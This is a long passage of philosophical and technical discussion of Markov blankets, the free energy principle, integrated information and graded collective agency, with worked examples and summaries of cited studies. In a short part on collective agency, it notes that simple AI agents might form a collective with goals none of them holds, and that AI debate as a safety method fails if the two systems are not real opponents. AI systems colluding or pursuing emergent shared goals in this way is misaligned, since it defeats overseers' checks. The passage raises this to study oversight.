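Some defenders of the free energy principle avoid the objection by giving up the claim that blankets are real boundaries. In a commentary, Ramstead describes the principle as a branch of physics and adopts instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are useful fictions. Ramstead also rejects the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets, regarding them as one mathematical object in two settings, static networks and systems that change over time. Similarly, 1 is the same number in the whole numbers and the real numbers, even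 though there are no whole numbers between 1 and 2 and infinitely many real numbers.

Bruineberg and colleagues answer that a Friston blanket must meet conditions beyond conditional independence, including restrictions on which states directly influence which others. They point out that Friston himself excludes some cases. For example, the present separates the past from the future in any system without memory, but it is not the kind of blanket his theory is about.

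Instrumentalism is consistent, and it suits a scientist who wants to predict behaviour. Van Es and Hipólito embrace its consequences. In their baseball example, someone studying how an outfielder catches a ball needs to consider a fairly small system. Someone studying the whole play has to include the other players and the score, and someone studying the outfielder's weekly leisure routine needs a still larger system. Van Es and Hipólito don't think there is any further question about which system is the real one. An instrumentalist of this sort has no use for a rule of composition, because what exists can't depend on what somebody is studying.

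Parr's commentary explains what else a blanket needs to be a boundary in space, using the example of three beads on a string with springs between them. The springs push neighbouring beads apart when they get too close and pull them back when they drift away. At the steady state, the positions of the outer beads are independent given the position of the middle one. It makes sense to call the middle bead a spatial boundary because the three positions lie on a common line and the springs make it very unlikely that two beads will be in the same place. The same pattern of independence could hold between three prices, which have no positions in space. Parr concludes that spatial boundaries require special models, not special blankets. This largely agrees with Bruineberg and colleagues, since the physics of the springs is what makes the statistical boundary a spatial one.

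Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, think that the contrast between blankets as tools and blankets as real boundaries is too sharp. A scientist might start with a blanket as a convenient summary, then add details such as how a cell produces its membrane. As the model's claims about causes become more specific, it is more reasonable to treat the model as a description of something real. On this view, the blanket is still useful because it specifies which parts of the model concern boundaries.

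Bruineberg and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea of a spectrum, but they don't think Pearl and Friston blankets lie at its two ends. A realist can use Pearl blankets to discover facts about the world, and an instrumentalist can treat Friston blankets as fictions. Seth and colleagues give a convincing account of how scientists come to trust a model. But if two scientists add equally good detail to models with different boundaries, both become more credible, and the spectrum gives no reason to choose between them.

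Another defence is that theories of mind don't usually have to derive the boundary between a person and the environment. Wiese notes in a commentary that functionalism, for example, also assumes such a boundary, so the free energy principle is no worse off. This is a fair defence of the principle as a theory of mind, but not as a rule for composition, because such a rule has to supply the boundary.

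### Letting the data choose

Software can now remove some of the modeller's discretion. Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection, an algorithm by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, takes measurements over time from many points in a physical system and labels each point as inside, blanket or outside. It looks for the labels that best explain the data, so the modeller doesn't have to name the internal states in advance, the way Friston named his eight particles.

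The algorithm represents the system's motion with a matrix that records how much each group of variables affects the others one time step later. With s for the outside, b for the blanket and z for the inside, it has the form

| | From s | From b | From z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To s** | A_ss | A_sb | 0 |
| **To b** | A_bs | A_bb | A_bz |
| **To z** | 0 | A_zb | A_zz |

The two zeros rule out direct influence between inside and outside. Because they are built into the model, the algorithm finds the blanket that best fits the data but does not by itself show that the system has one. People still choose which points to measure.

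Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adapts the algorithm for product design and distinguishes three things called Markov blankets: Pearl's mathematical structure, Friston's interpretation of it as a physical surface, and the result of Beck and Ramstead's procedure. Possati's derivations use only the mathematics and the procedure. Possati uses Friston's interpretation to explain why the result should count as the surface of an object, such as the wall, rim and handle of a cup. Possati therefore accepts the interpretation without claiming to derive it, which is how Bruineberg and colleagues think it should be treated.

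Possati's version of the algorithm searches for a boundary that fits the data, but it also penalises boundaries that fail a designer's requirements for what the object should do. When the data are completely uninformative, the requirements alone determine the type of boundary, and in simulations with weak data they have the most influence. A gradual change in the requirements can cause a sudden switch from one type of boundary to another, even though nothing in the physical system has changed.

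This is reasonable for a designer, who is deciding what to make. It would not work for finding out what already exists, because two people with different purposes could find different boundaries in the same object. The original algorithm does better at this, but only when the data are good enough to favour one blanket.

### How a model can track a real boundary

None of this shows that blankets exist only in scientists' models. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that networks can reveal how a physical system is put together when scientists use them to plan interventions. For example, a model that treats a cell's membrane as the blanket between inside and outside predicts that the inside will not respond if experimenters change the chemistry outside while holding the membrane's state fixed. If the inside does respond, the model omits a route between them, so the experiment can show that the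 model is wrong even though the modeller chose its variables.

This kind of test can rule out a bad blanket, but several blankets can pass it. Experiments could support one blanket around an organelle, another around the cell and a third around the organ. In the knee-jerk network, holding either the hammer or the muscle signal fixed would stop the motor command from responding to the doctor's intention. Evidence for one of these blankets is not evidence against the others, so deciding which is the real boundary requires a further criterion.

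Kiverstein and Kirchhoff offer self-production as the criterion. Veit and Browning suggest in their commentary that the boundaries that matter for living things are those that contribute to survival and reproduction. Either criterion might be right, but then it would determine the boundary, and the blanket would describe the result. The exactness that made blankets attractive would also be lost. Two variables are either conditionally independent or not, but self-production seems to be a matter of degree, like van Inwagen's criterion of life. Raja and colleagues accept this, following William James in treating the boundary of the mind as vague and extending the idea to the boundary of life.

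## The view that a group is unified only to a degree

If life and self-production come in degrees, one response is to stop looking for an exact boundary. On this view, there is no moment at which several things become one system. They behave more or less as a single agent would, and the useful question is how closely. Beni already accepts part of this view, that living wholes lack sharp borders.

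Rovane (2014) gives a reason to think that unity comes in degrees. On her account, the rational unity of an agent always comes from effort and will, and it can exist in a group of people, in a whole human life or in just a part of one person. If people achieve this unity through effort, they can presumably achieve it partially.

A graded view of this kind is about unity, not existence, so the argument from vagueness doesn't count against it. But it needs a way to measure how unified a group is.

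### When a model with one agent is accurate

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose that a group is a collective agent when we can predict its joint behaviour by treating it as the rational pursuit of a goal. People already talk this way when they say that a country wants something. The test concerns only behaviour, so the members don't need to share intentions or even know about each other. The motive is AI safety, because several simple AI agents might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has.

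The framework begins with a causal game, a diagram of variables with arrows for causal influence, in which some variables are decisions and others are the agents' payoffs. Every variable has a mechanism that sets its value, and the mechanism behind a decision is the agent's strategy. A strategy can respond to other mechanisms, as when a shopkeeper changes pricing policy after learning that a rival has done so. A decision-maker counts as an agent if its strategy is a rational response to some goal, whatever the other mechanisms are. A rational response is usually taken to be a best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff given what everyone else is doing.

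This definition alone is too broad, because it makes anything an agent if indifference counts as a goal. If all outcomes are equally good for a stone, then whatever the stone does is the best it can do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in response to some change in the other mechanisms.

The next step is causal abstraction, which compares a detailed model with a simpler one. The modeller says which detailed variables correspond to each simple variable, and how to translate both their values and any interventions on their mechanisms. Roughly, the simple model is a valid abstraction if

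P(τ(V) | do(y)) = P(V\* | do(ω(y))).

Here V stands for the detailed variables, V\* for the simple ones, and y for an intervention on the detailed model. The map τ translates values, and ω translates interventions. Changing the detailed model and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the simple model. A group is a collective agent if a valid simple model contains a single agent in the group's place.

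Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be agents in this sense. If none of the members' mechanisms respond to anything, and the simple model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends, then the group can't be a non-trivial agent either. For example, a wall of synchronized clocks is not an agent.

### An actor and a critic

An actor-critic system is a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic is optimised for accurate predictions and the actor for high ones, so neither is optimised for the reward itself.

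Suppose that pulling the left lever opens a door 20% of the time and pulling the right lever opens it 70% of the time. An open door brings a reward with probability 0.9, and a closed door with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the left lever and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for the right, so the actor pulls the right. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.74 for the left and 0.34 for the right, and the actor switches to the left.

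A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for all values of these probabilities, which makes the model with one reward-maximising agent a valid abstraction of the pair. This model also explains why the pair acts as if it wanted the door open or closed, even though the standard analysis finds no incentive to influence the door in either part alone.

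The match is exact because the critic's predictions are exact. A critic that is still learning will sometimes mislead the actor. The one-agent model will then be only approximately right, and the actor and critic will be unified only to a degree.

### Countries that vote

To measure such degrees, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's payoff is

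aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The values of a, b and d vary between citizens. Everyone gains from some pollution at home, but the gains shrink as it rises, and everyone suffers from the total. The researchers then lowered a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would pollute as a result.

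The simple model treats each country as one agent with a payoff of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the country's, and the researchers tested it on 500 new examples. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicts that pollution will stay the same.

| Voting rule | How the country decides | Error of the model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
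|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Chooses the level with the highest total payoff, and uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median | Takes the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | Lets one citizen, drawn at random, decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The percentages in the last column depend on more than how unified each country is. Under VCG, a country maximises the sum of its citizens' payoffs, and that sum has the same form as one citizen's payoff. The model with one agent per country is therefore exactly right, and the missing 5% comes from the neural network's errors. Under the random dictator rule, each country does what one rational citizen wants, so it behaves like a single agent in every vote, but a different one each time. Someone who knew the preferences of the five dictators could calculate the pollution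 exactly. The negative score reflects how little information the network had about who was in charge.

The modeller also chooses the grouping and can group citizens by age instead of by country, although whether the resulting model predicts well is a matter of fact. This freedom is less of a problem here than it was for Markov blankets, because someone who thinks that unity comes in degrees doesn't need a single grouping to be the correct one.

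Whether agents that want the same thing form a single agent depends partly on how they reason about each other. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If each responds only to what the other is doing, they can keep choosing 0, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both, so the pair is not a collective agent. But if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, they always reach the better outcome, and modelling them as one agent becomes valid.

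### Ten language models and a hidden number

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it is an open question whether, and how far, copies of one language model can achieve more together than separately. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested this with 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They exchanged no messages and didn't know how many others there were, so they were an even looser group than an AI collective. The game is hard because if all ten agents lower their guesses after hearing "too high", the total drops too far and then swings back and forth, so the agents do better if they settle into different roles.

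A third of the groups received plain instructions. In another third, each agent also received an invented persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who loves classical music. In the remaining groups, each agent received a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. Suppose that a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. The position of one switch gives no information about the light, but the two positions together settle whether it is on. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that the information two sources give about a target has four parts:

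I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

The redundant part is available from either source. In one of Riedl's tests, the sources were two agents' current guesses and the target was the pair's next guesses. This measure differs from IIT's because it comes from observing the agents, involves no search for the weakest cut, and doesn't require choosing among overlapping groups.

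About 32% of the groups showed statistically significant synergy between pairs of agents. This included 37% of groups with plain instructions, 44% with personas, and 18% with personas whose agents also thought about each other. Riedl also measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. Their predictive power was close to zero in groups with plain instructions or personas alone, and clearly positive in groups whose agents thought about each other. Those groups therefore look the least unified when measured by pairwise synergy and the most unified when measured by three-agent prediction.

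The results also depend on the analysis. Riedl had sorted guesses into two categories, high and low. With three categories and a stricter comparison that removed effects simple, uncoordinated agents would also produce, only the groups whose agents thought about each other still showed significant synergy. Riedl regards this as the better test of coordination. Another test compared how well the group's error and the individual guesses each predicted the group's next error. The result was highly significant across all groups combined, but only about 3.5% of groups passed individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. These methods are better at detecting synergy somewhere in a large sample than at measuring how unified a particular group is.

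Despite these differences, the groups' success rates were about the same under all three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with plenty of both did better. Riedl's explanation is that the agents need to work toward the same goal while contributing different things.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which target to use, how long the time step should be or how to measure redundancy. They recommend making these choices on theoretical grounds and checking whether the result holds under other choices. Anyone who says that a group is highly unified therefore has to say which scale they are using, and there is no agreed scale yet.

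### Integrated information in teams and schools

Other researchers have borrowed their scale from IIT. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, studied 68 groups of four people who worked on tasks such as solving puzzles and thinking of uses for a brick. Some groups talked face to face and others used text chat. Engel and Malone recorded who was speaking or typing at each moment, and calculated

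Φ_E = I(X_now; X_later) − Σ I(M_now; M_later).

X is the state of the whole group, and the sum covers two subgroups M, divided where they are most independent. The score measures how much better the whole group's activity predicts its own future than the two subgroups separately predict theirs. For the face-to-face groups, "later" meant two seconds, the delay at which the average score peaked.

Groups with higher scores performed better across the range of tasks, with a correlation of 0.37. The scores account for about 14% of the variation in performance between groups, and the correlation falls to 0.29 without one borderline outlier. Engel and Malone also found, from the editing histories of 999 Wikipedia articles, that groups of editors who produced better articles tended to have higher scores. In samples of internet traffic, the score rose over six years even though each sample contained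 the same number of machines.

These scores are proxies for integrated information. IIT requires interventions, but Engel and Malone only observed what the groups did. For example, two people in separate rooms could follow scripts written in advance, with one speaking at random times and the other repeating each remark two seconds later. The proxy would give them a positive score even though neither can hear the other. Silencing one would not change what the other says, which would show that they are not connected. Engel and Malone mention the exclusion postulate but do not apply it. They scored each team only as a whole, and a pair of talkative members might have scored higher than the team.

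*Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory* (Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2020) used IIT's own formula, the Φ of IIT 3.0. The researchers filmed 13 schools of two to five ayu, a Japanese river fish, in a shallow tank. They counted a fish as "on" when another fish was within a certain distance and inside its field of view, and "off" otherwise. They tried many distances and fields of view. The table gives the average Φ for a full field of view and for one with a 36-degree blind spot.

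| Number of fish | All-round vision | With a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.391 | 1.470 |

A blind spot lowers Φ in schools of two or three fish and raises it in schools of four or five. Simpler measures of shared information did not show this reversal, which Niizato and colleagues link to leadership. When fish have a blind spot, the front fish often sees no others and is off while the rest are on. In the larger schools with the clearest effect, when only one fish was off, it was the one in front 82% to 96% of the time, and the weakest cut usually separated it from the others. The method partly explains where the weakest cut fell, because the researchers saved computing time by considering only cuts that isolate a single fish.

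The study used IIT's formula, but not the inputs the theory requires. Niizato and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the films instead of intervening, and assumed that every fish influences every other. When they simulated fish that ignore each other, Φ was still above zero and grew with the number of fish. This is partly because of how they defined the states. If fish can see all round, whenever one is near another, the other is also near it, so both must be on. This makes their states dependent regardless of behaviour, and some of the apparent unity of the real schools may have the same origin. Because each fish was modelled as a single switch, the study also can't show whether a school is more integrated than the brain of one of its members, which must be known before the school can be called a system under IIT.

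### What the degree is a degree of

A defender of sharp boundaries can accept all these measurements and still object that a degree of agency has to belong to something that already exists. The score of 88.6% belongs to a set of countries, and the Φ of 0.517 to schools of four fish. On this objection, the graded view assumes the kind of boundary it was supposed to replace, because someone has already decided which citizens or fish to treat as a whole before measuring how unified they are. And if Sider is right that it is never vague how many things there are, that whole cannot exist only to a degree.

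A universalist can answer that every collection makes up an object, so there is always something that has the score, even if the score is close to zero. Alternatively, the score can belong to the members jointly. The citizens of a country together pollute as much as one rational agent would, and this can be true whether or not they make up a further object. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition fits this second answer well, because it only concerns which models predict accurately.

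Both answers abandon restricted composition. Anyone who says that only sufficiently unified groups make up a further object has to name a cut-off, and ninety per cent would be as arbitrary as 1.34 millimetres.

For many purposes, it is enough to know how unified a group is. One proposed safety method has two AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, and it works only if they are real opponents. Someone running the debate therefore needs to know how well a shared goal would predict what the two systems do, which is a matter of degree.

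The objection is much harder to answer if the whole is supposed to be conscious. Riedl warns against treating synergy as evidence of consciousness, and a score for how well a model predicts behaviour is no better evidence. IIT allows an experience to be richer or poorer, but it is hard to understand what it would mean for the subject having that experience to be only 88.6% present.

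## Whether real systems have exact Markov blankets

In the Gaussian example, the blanket condition held if and only if one matrix entry was exactly zero. A sharp rule for boundaries could use this condition if real systems have such zeros. Friston expected them because many forces act only over short distances.

In a system that is out of equilibrium, as every living thing is, a membrane can be the only route between two regions without making them independent given the membrane's state.

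### A blanket that leaks

Suppose that a blanket b influences an inside μ and an outside η, and that there are no other influences between the three. Each variable also drifts back towards zero and receives its own random noise, which would give it a variance of 1 if nothing else affected it:

db/dt = −b + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + b/2 + noise

dη/dt = −η + b/2 + noise

At the steady state, μ and η have a covariance of 0.125. The present value of b accounts for only half of this (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625). The partial correlation between μ and η, which is their correlation at any fixed value of b, is about 0.06. Because this isn't zero, b isn't a Markov blanket, even though it is the only link between the inside and the outside.

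The leak arises because μ and η take time to respond to b, so their present values partly reflect where b was a moment ago. Someone who knows only where b is now can therefore use μ to infer something about where b was, and so about η.

If μ and η act back on b exactly as strongly as b acts on them, the leak disappears and the precision matrix contains a true zero. But organisms lack this symmetry. A cell affects its surroundings differently from how they affect it.

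Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston's papers contained two definitions of a blanket. In 2013 he defined it by which states directly influence which others, and later by conditional independence at the steady state. They proved that neither definition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has a single external, sensory, active and internal variable, and every influence that the 2013 definition allows has a strength of −2/3. The internal and external variables never influence each other directly, but their partial correlation given the other two is about 0.15, so they are not conditionally independent.

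Later versions of the theory add conditions to rule out such cases, mostly by restricting the circulating part of the motion, Q. Biehl and colleagues show that when one set of these restrictions is combined with the 2013 definition, the four groups of states form a chain in which sensory states can't directly influence internal states and active states can't directly influence external ones. The names "sensory" and "active" then seem hard to justify.

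Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how special a system has to be to have an exact blanket. They studied linear systems in which the influences between variables are weak. With one variable of each kind and noise of the same strength as above, the entry in the precision matrix that links the outside to the inside is approximately

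−¼ (C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa).

C_ηs is how strongly the sensory variable s influences the outside, C_μa is how strongly the active variable a influences the inside, and so on. The entry is zero if the two products happen to cancel or if enough of the influences are missing. The three-variable example has only one product, and the formula gives −¼ × ½ × ½ = −0.063, close to the exact value of −0.056.

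Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues conclude that exact Markov blankets occur only for a very narrow range of parameters. These cases include systems whose influences are perfectly symmetric and some weakly connected loops in which influence runs in only one direction.

### Tests on two nonlinear models

Linear systems may be too simple to represent life, so Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested two standard nonlinear models in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*. In both models, the inside and the outside have no direct link.

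The first model joins two Lorenz systems, each with three variables whose motion is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start soon become large. One variable from each system influences the other system, and these two variables form the proposed blanket. The other two variables of one system are the inside, and those of the other system are the outside. Friston and colleagues had earlier found a blanket in this model, but only after replacing its true probability distribution with a Gaussian approximation.

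Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories from random starting points and divided the range of each variable into 25 bins. They then estimated the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the inside gives about the outside once the blanket is known. It is zero if and only if the blanket is exact. Six variables with 25 bins each give about 244 million combinations, far more than the number of trajectories, so the estimate could be above zero even for an exact blanket. The researchers therefore ran the same test on two unconnected Lorenz systems. The estimate was close to zero for the unconnected pair and clearly higher for the connected one. The blanket that Friston and colleagues had found was therefore a property of the approximation, which is all they had claimed.

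The second model is a kinetic Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and also use for networks of neurons. It has six units, each either +1 or −1. At each step one unit updates, and the probability of its new value depends on the units connected to it. With only six units, the researchers could calculate the probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from simulations.

If each pair of units influences each other equally, the model settles into equilibrium, where a film of it would look the same when run backwards. The probability of a state then depends only on its energy. Since the inside and the outside have no direct link, the energy is the sum of two parts, and the probability is a product:

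p(μ, b, η) ∝ exp(−E₁(μ, b)) × exp(−E₂(b, η)).

For any fixed b, one factor depends only on the inside and the other only on the outside. This is the blanket condition, so Friston's expectation is correct at equilibrium.

The researchers made the influences unequal to move the model away from equilibrium. They tested 10,000 random sets of connection strengths over a range of temperatures and calculated the entropy production, which measures how easily one could tell a film of the system from the same film run backwards. The further the system was from equilibrium by this measure, the more its blanket leaked. The leak was especially large near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

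This result is awkward for a theory about living things, because an organism stays alive by keeping away from equilibrium. But a cell has far more than six variables, and defenders of the free energy principle think this matters.

### Whether large systems leak less

In their reply to the linear analysis, Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that a missing influence doesn't in general guarantee independence. (Heins also worked on the Lorenz and Ising study.) They then derive exact conditions under which it does. For a linear system with the usual restrictions on its circulating motion, the blanket is exact when

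Q_ηs H_sμ = 0.

Q_ηs contains the circulating links between external and sensory variables, and H_sμ contains the entries of the precision matrix that link sensory and internal variables. Each entry in their product is a sum over the sensory variables. A sensory variable contributes to the sum only if it has both a circulating link to the external variable and a statistical link to the internal one.

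Heins and Da Costa argue that such overlaps become rare in large systems where each variable interacts with only a few others. Suppose that each external and each internal variable is linked to three randomly chosen sensory variables. With ten sensory variables, a given external variable and a given internal one share none 29% of the time. With a thousand, this rises to 99.1%.

But an exact blanket requires every pair of external and internal variables to be independent given the blanket. With ten of each, about 71 of the 100 pairs would share a sensory variable and so be dependent. With a thousand of each, the share would fall below 1%, but the number of dependent pairs would rise to about 9,000 out of a million. Real links also aren't random, since the variables in a thin membrane are next to both the inside and the outside.

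For nonlinear systems, Heins and Da Costa also require that the circulating link between two variables not depend on any third variable. They expect this to hold for neighbouring cells or animals in a group, but say researchers still need to check it in realistic models.

Another reply relaxes the definition. *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) considers systems whose exchange with their environment is controlled but not strictly sparse. The paper shows that this arrangement is ubiquitous in systems with many dimensions, which proves a conjecture of Friston's. This helps defend the free energy principle, because it suggests that the principle applies widely even if exact blankets are rare. It doesn't help with composition, because a rule that only some collections satisfy can't rest on a property that nearly all large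 systems have, and "controlled" is a less precise condition than "zero".

### Blankets that include the past

The leak in the three-variable example came from not knowing b's past values. With a complete record of b, the leak disappears, because the inside and the outside each respond to a known signal plus their own noise, and the two noise sources are independent of each other.

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) make this point in general in *Embracing sensorimotor history*. They argue that there is rarely a reason to expect internal and external states to be independent given only the present sensory and active states, and often a reason to expect dependence. Given the whole history of those sensory and active states, however, independence holds under mild assumptions. Sakthivadivel (2022), who defends the theory in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the version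 based on momentary states doesn't suit some simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on paths restores its explanatory power. Critics and defenders therefore largely agree on using histories rather than momentary states, which is the best answer to the objection that blankets are never exact.

This answer makes exact blankets far too common. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, consider a row of points, each of which directly influences only its neighbours. Every point at every moment has a blanket made up of points close to it in space and time, and so does every larger patch, whatever is happening there. They call the definition "too expansive to be of practical use". Requiring the blanket to stay in one place doesn't solve the problem, since any stretch of an unlit fuse would still qualify as an object.

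Long-range forces lead to the same difficulty. The Moon's gravity pulls directly on the water inside a cell as well as on the membrane, and the state of the membrane's molecules doesn't capture its effect on the water. Including the gravitational field at the membrane could restore the blanket. But the field and matter on any other closed surface would form a blanket equally well, even if that surface cut through the middle of the cell. Every region would then count as bounded, which is close to universalism.

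### How much leak is too much

Real systems might need only approximate Markov blankets. Physicists treat planets as spheres and gases as collections of tiny billiard balls, and nobody thinks this makes planets or gases unreal. But a rule of composition needs a limit on what counts as "approximately independent", and the free energy principle doesn't supply one.

The Gaussian example shows the problem. The diagonal entries of its precision matrix were 2, and the entry that linked the inside to the outside was 0. Suppose that this entry is 0.1 instead. The size of the partial correlation between inside and outside is then 0.1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.05. The leak, measured as conditional mutual information, is

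−½ ln(1 − 0.05²) ≈ 0.00125 nats,

where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Larger entries give larger leaks:

| Entry linking inside and outside | Size of partial correlation | Leak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.144 |

In the last row, the inside is linked as strongly to the outside as to the blanket, and nobody would call b a boundary. In the second row, the leak is so small that most scientists would ignore it. The leak grows smoothly between these two rows, with no obvious place to set a limit, as in the film of the hammer. A limit of 0.00125 nats would be as arbitrary as one of 1.34 millimetres, and without an exact limit, some systems are borderline cases of having a blanket.

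Requiring exactly zero avoids this, but few ordinary things would then have blankets at any given moment. Scientists also could not confirm that a system meets the standard. They would need about 3,100 independent measurements to have an 80% chance of distinguishing even a partial correlation of 0.05 from zero at the usual 5% significance level.

A defender could borrow IIT's strategy and draw the boundary wherever the leak is smallest. However, the leak always falls to zero if the blanket includes everything outside the system, so the rule would need a penalty for large blankets, and somebody would have to choose its size.

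Engineers can set a limit that suits their purpose. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (Thomas, Hashash and Saad, 2026) proposes a wireless network for robots, drones and vehicles in which each machine has a software counterpart that reasons on its behalf. Each counterpart regularly estimates the conditional mutual information between its internal states and the variables that might belong to its blanket. When two robots approach the same corridor, each one's states enter the other's blanket and the network opens a link between them. When the messages on a link are no longer worth the resources needed to send them, the link closes and the blanket shrinks. This is a sensible way to save bandwidth, but it would be absurd as a rule for what exists, because a more efficient radio could change how many things there are.

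Another option is to give up the limit and treat the blanket as a matter of degree. One could assign each place in a system a value for how well it shields one side from the other, making the blanket a continuous density. Like a map of population density without city borders, it could be exact at every point without containing a boundary. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know how separate a cell is from its surroundings, but it wouldn't determine where the cell ends.

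### Finding blankets in data

Beck and Ramstead accept that blankets are everywhere and look for a way to choose among them. Their algorithm labels each measured element, such as a particle or a point along a fuse, as inside, boundary or outside. The labels can change over time, but an element must be part of the boundary before it can go from inside to outside. Possati later adapted the algorithm for product design.

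The algorithm assumes that a few hidden variables that obey the blanket structure can summarise what the elements in each group are doing. It alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the hidden variables until the two are consistent. If several divisions fit the data, it favours the one that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

Besides choosing what to measure, the user sets three things that affect the boundary:

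- the maximum number of objects
- how many hidden variables each group can have
- how many different kinds of behaviour, or "roles", each group can have

Beck and Ramstead also assume that the hidden variables change according to linear equations. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each problem and generally reported the run with the best score. The score rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

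One test used Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and makes the ball at the far end swing out. An older method that looks for a fixed blanket found a single object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. The boundary then consisted of balls briefly moving fast because of a collision, so it was empty most of the time. In the second most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, the moving ball on one side was the object, and the moving ball on the other side was the environment.

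Both solutions match ways people see the toy, either as one pendulum or as two groups of balls that hit each other. But the solutions identify different objects, even though the balls and their movements are the same.

In simulations of a burning fuse, the algorithm also labelled the moving zone of combustion as an object, with a boundary at the front and back, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. Allowing the boundary to move through matter removes Friston's reason for denying that a candle flame has a blanket, and also helps with cells that constantly renew their membranes. On some runs, the algorithm instead labelled the burnt part of the fuse behind the flame as the object. Those solutions had lower scores, so here the preference for simplicity did favour the flame.

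In a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to eleven objects, and the algorithm found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Several of these are the same part at different stages, so the algorithm counted the membrane as a new object when its behaviour changed. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching from one object to another.

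The oddest result came from a single Lorenz system, whose path loops around one region for a while and then crosses to another. The algorithm had only one moving point to label, and it labeled that point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" on the way across. Beck and Ramstead reasonably interpret this as a change of phase, but the labels no longer identify which parts make up a whole.

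None of these results shows that there is a unique correct division. A score can rank the two solutions for Newton's cradle, but the ranking depends on the user's model, and a model with more hidden variables or nonlinear equations might reverse it. Beck and Ramstead say that choosing among blankets requires a principle of simplicity from outside the free energy principle. They claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, and say they don't mean to give the objects they label any "metaphysical significance".

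## Whether integrated information gives one exact answer for every physical system

Beck and Ramstead had to look outside the free energy principle for a way to choose among blankets, but IIT includes its own rule. The rule is to compare all the ways to divide a piece of matter into units and group those units into candidates, then choose the candidate with the highest integrated information. If a highest value always exists, the boundary doesn't depend on who is modelling the system.

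However, IIT defines integrated information only for models of a particular kind, and it is doubtful that all physical systems fit them.

### Continuous quantities and memory

The networks in IIT's examples have units that take a few possible states and update in steps. They are also Markovian, or memoryless, meaning the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that the Φ of IIT 3.0 has no definite value for physical systems in general, for three reasons.

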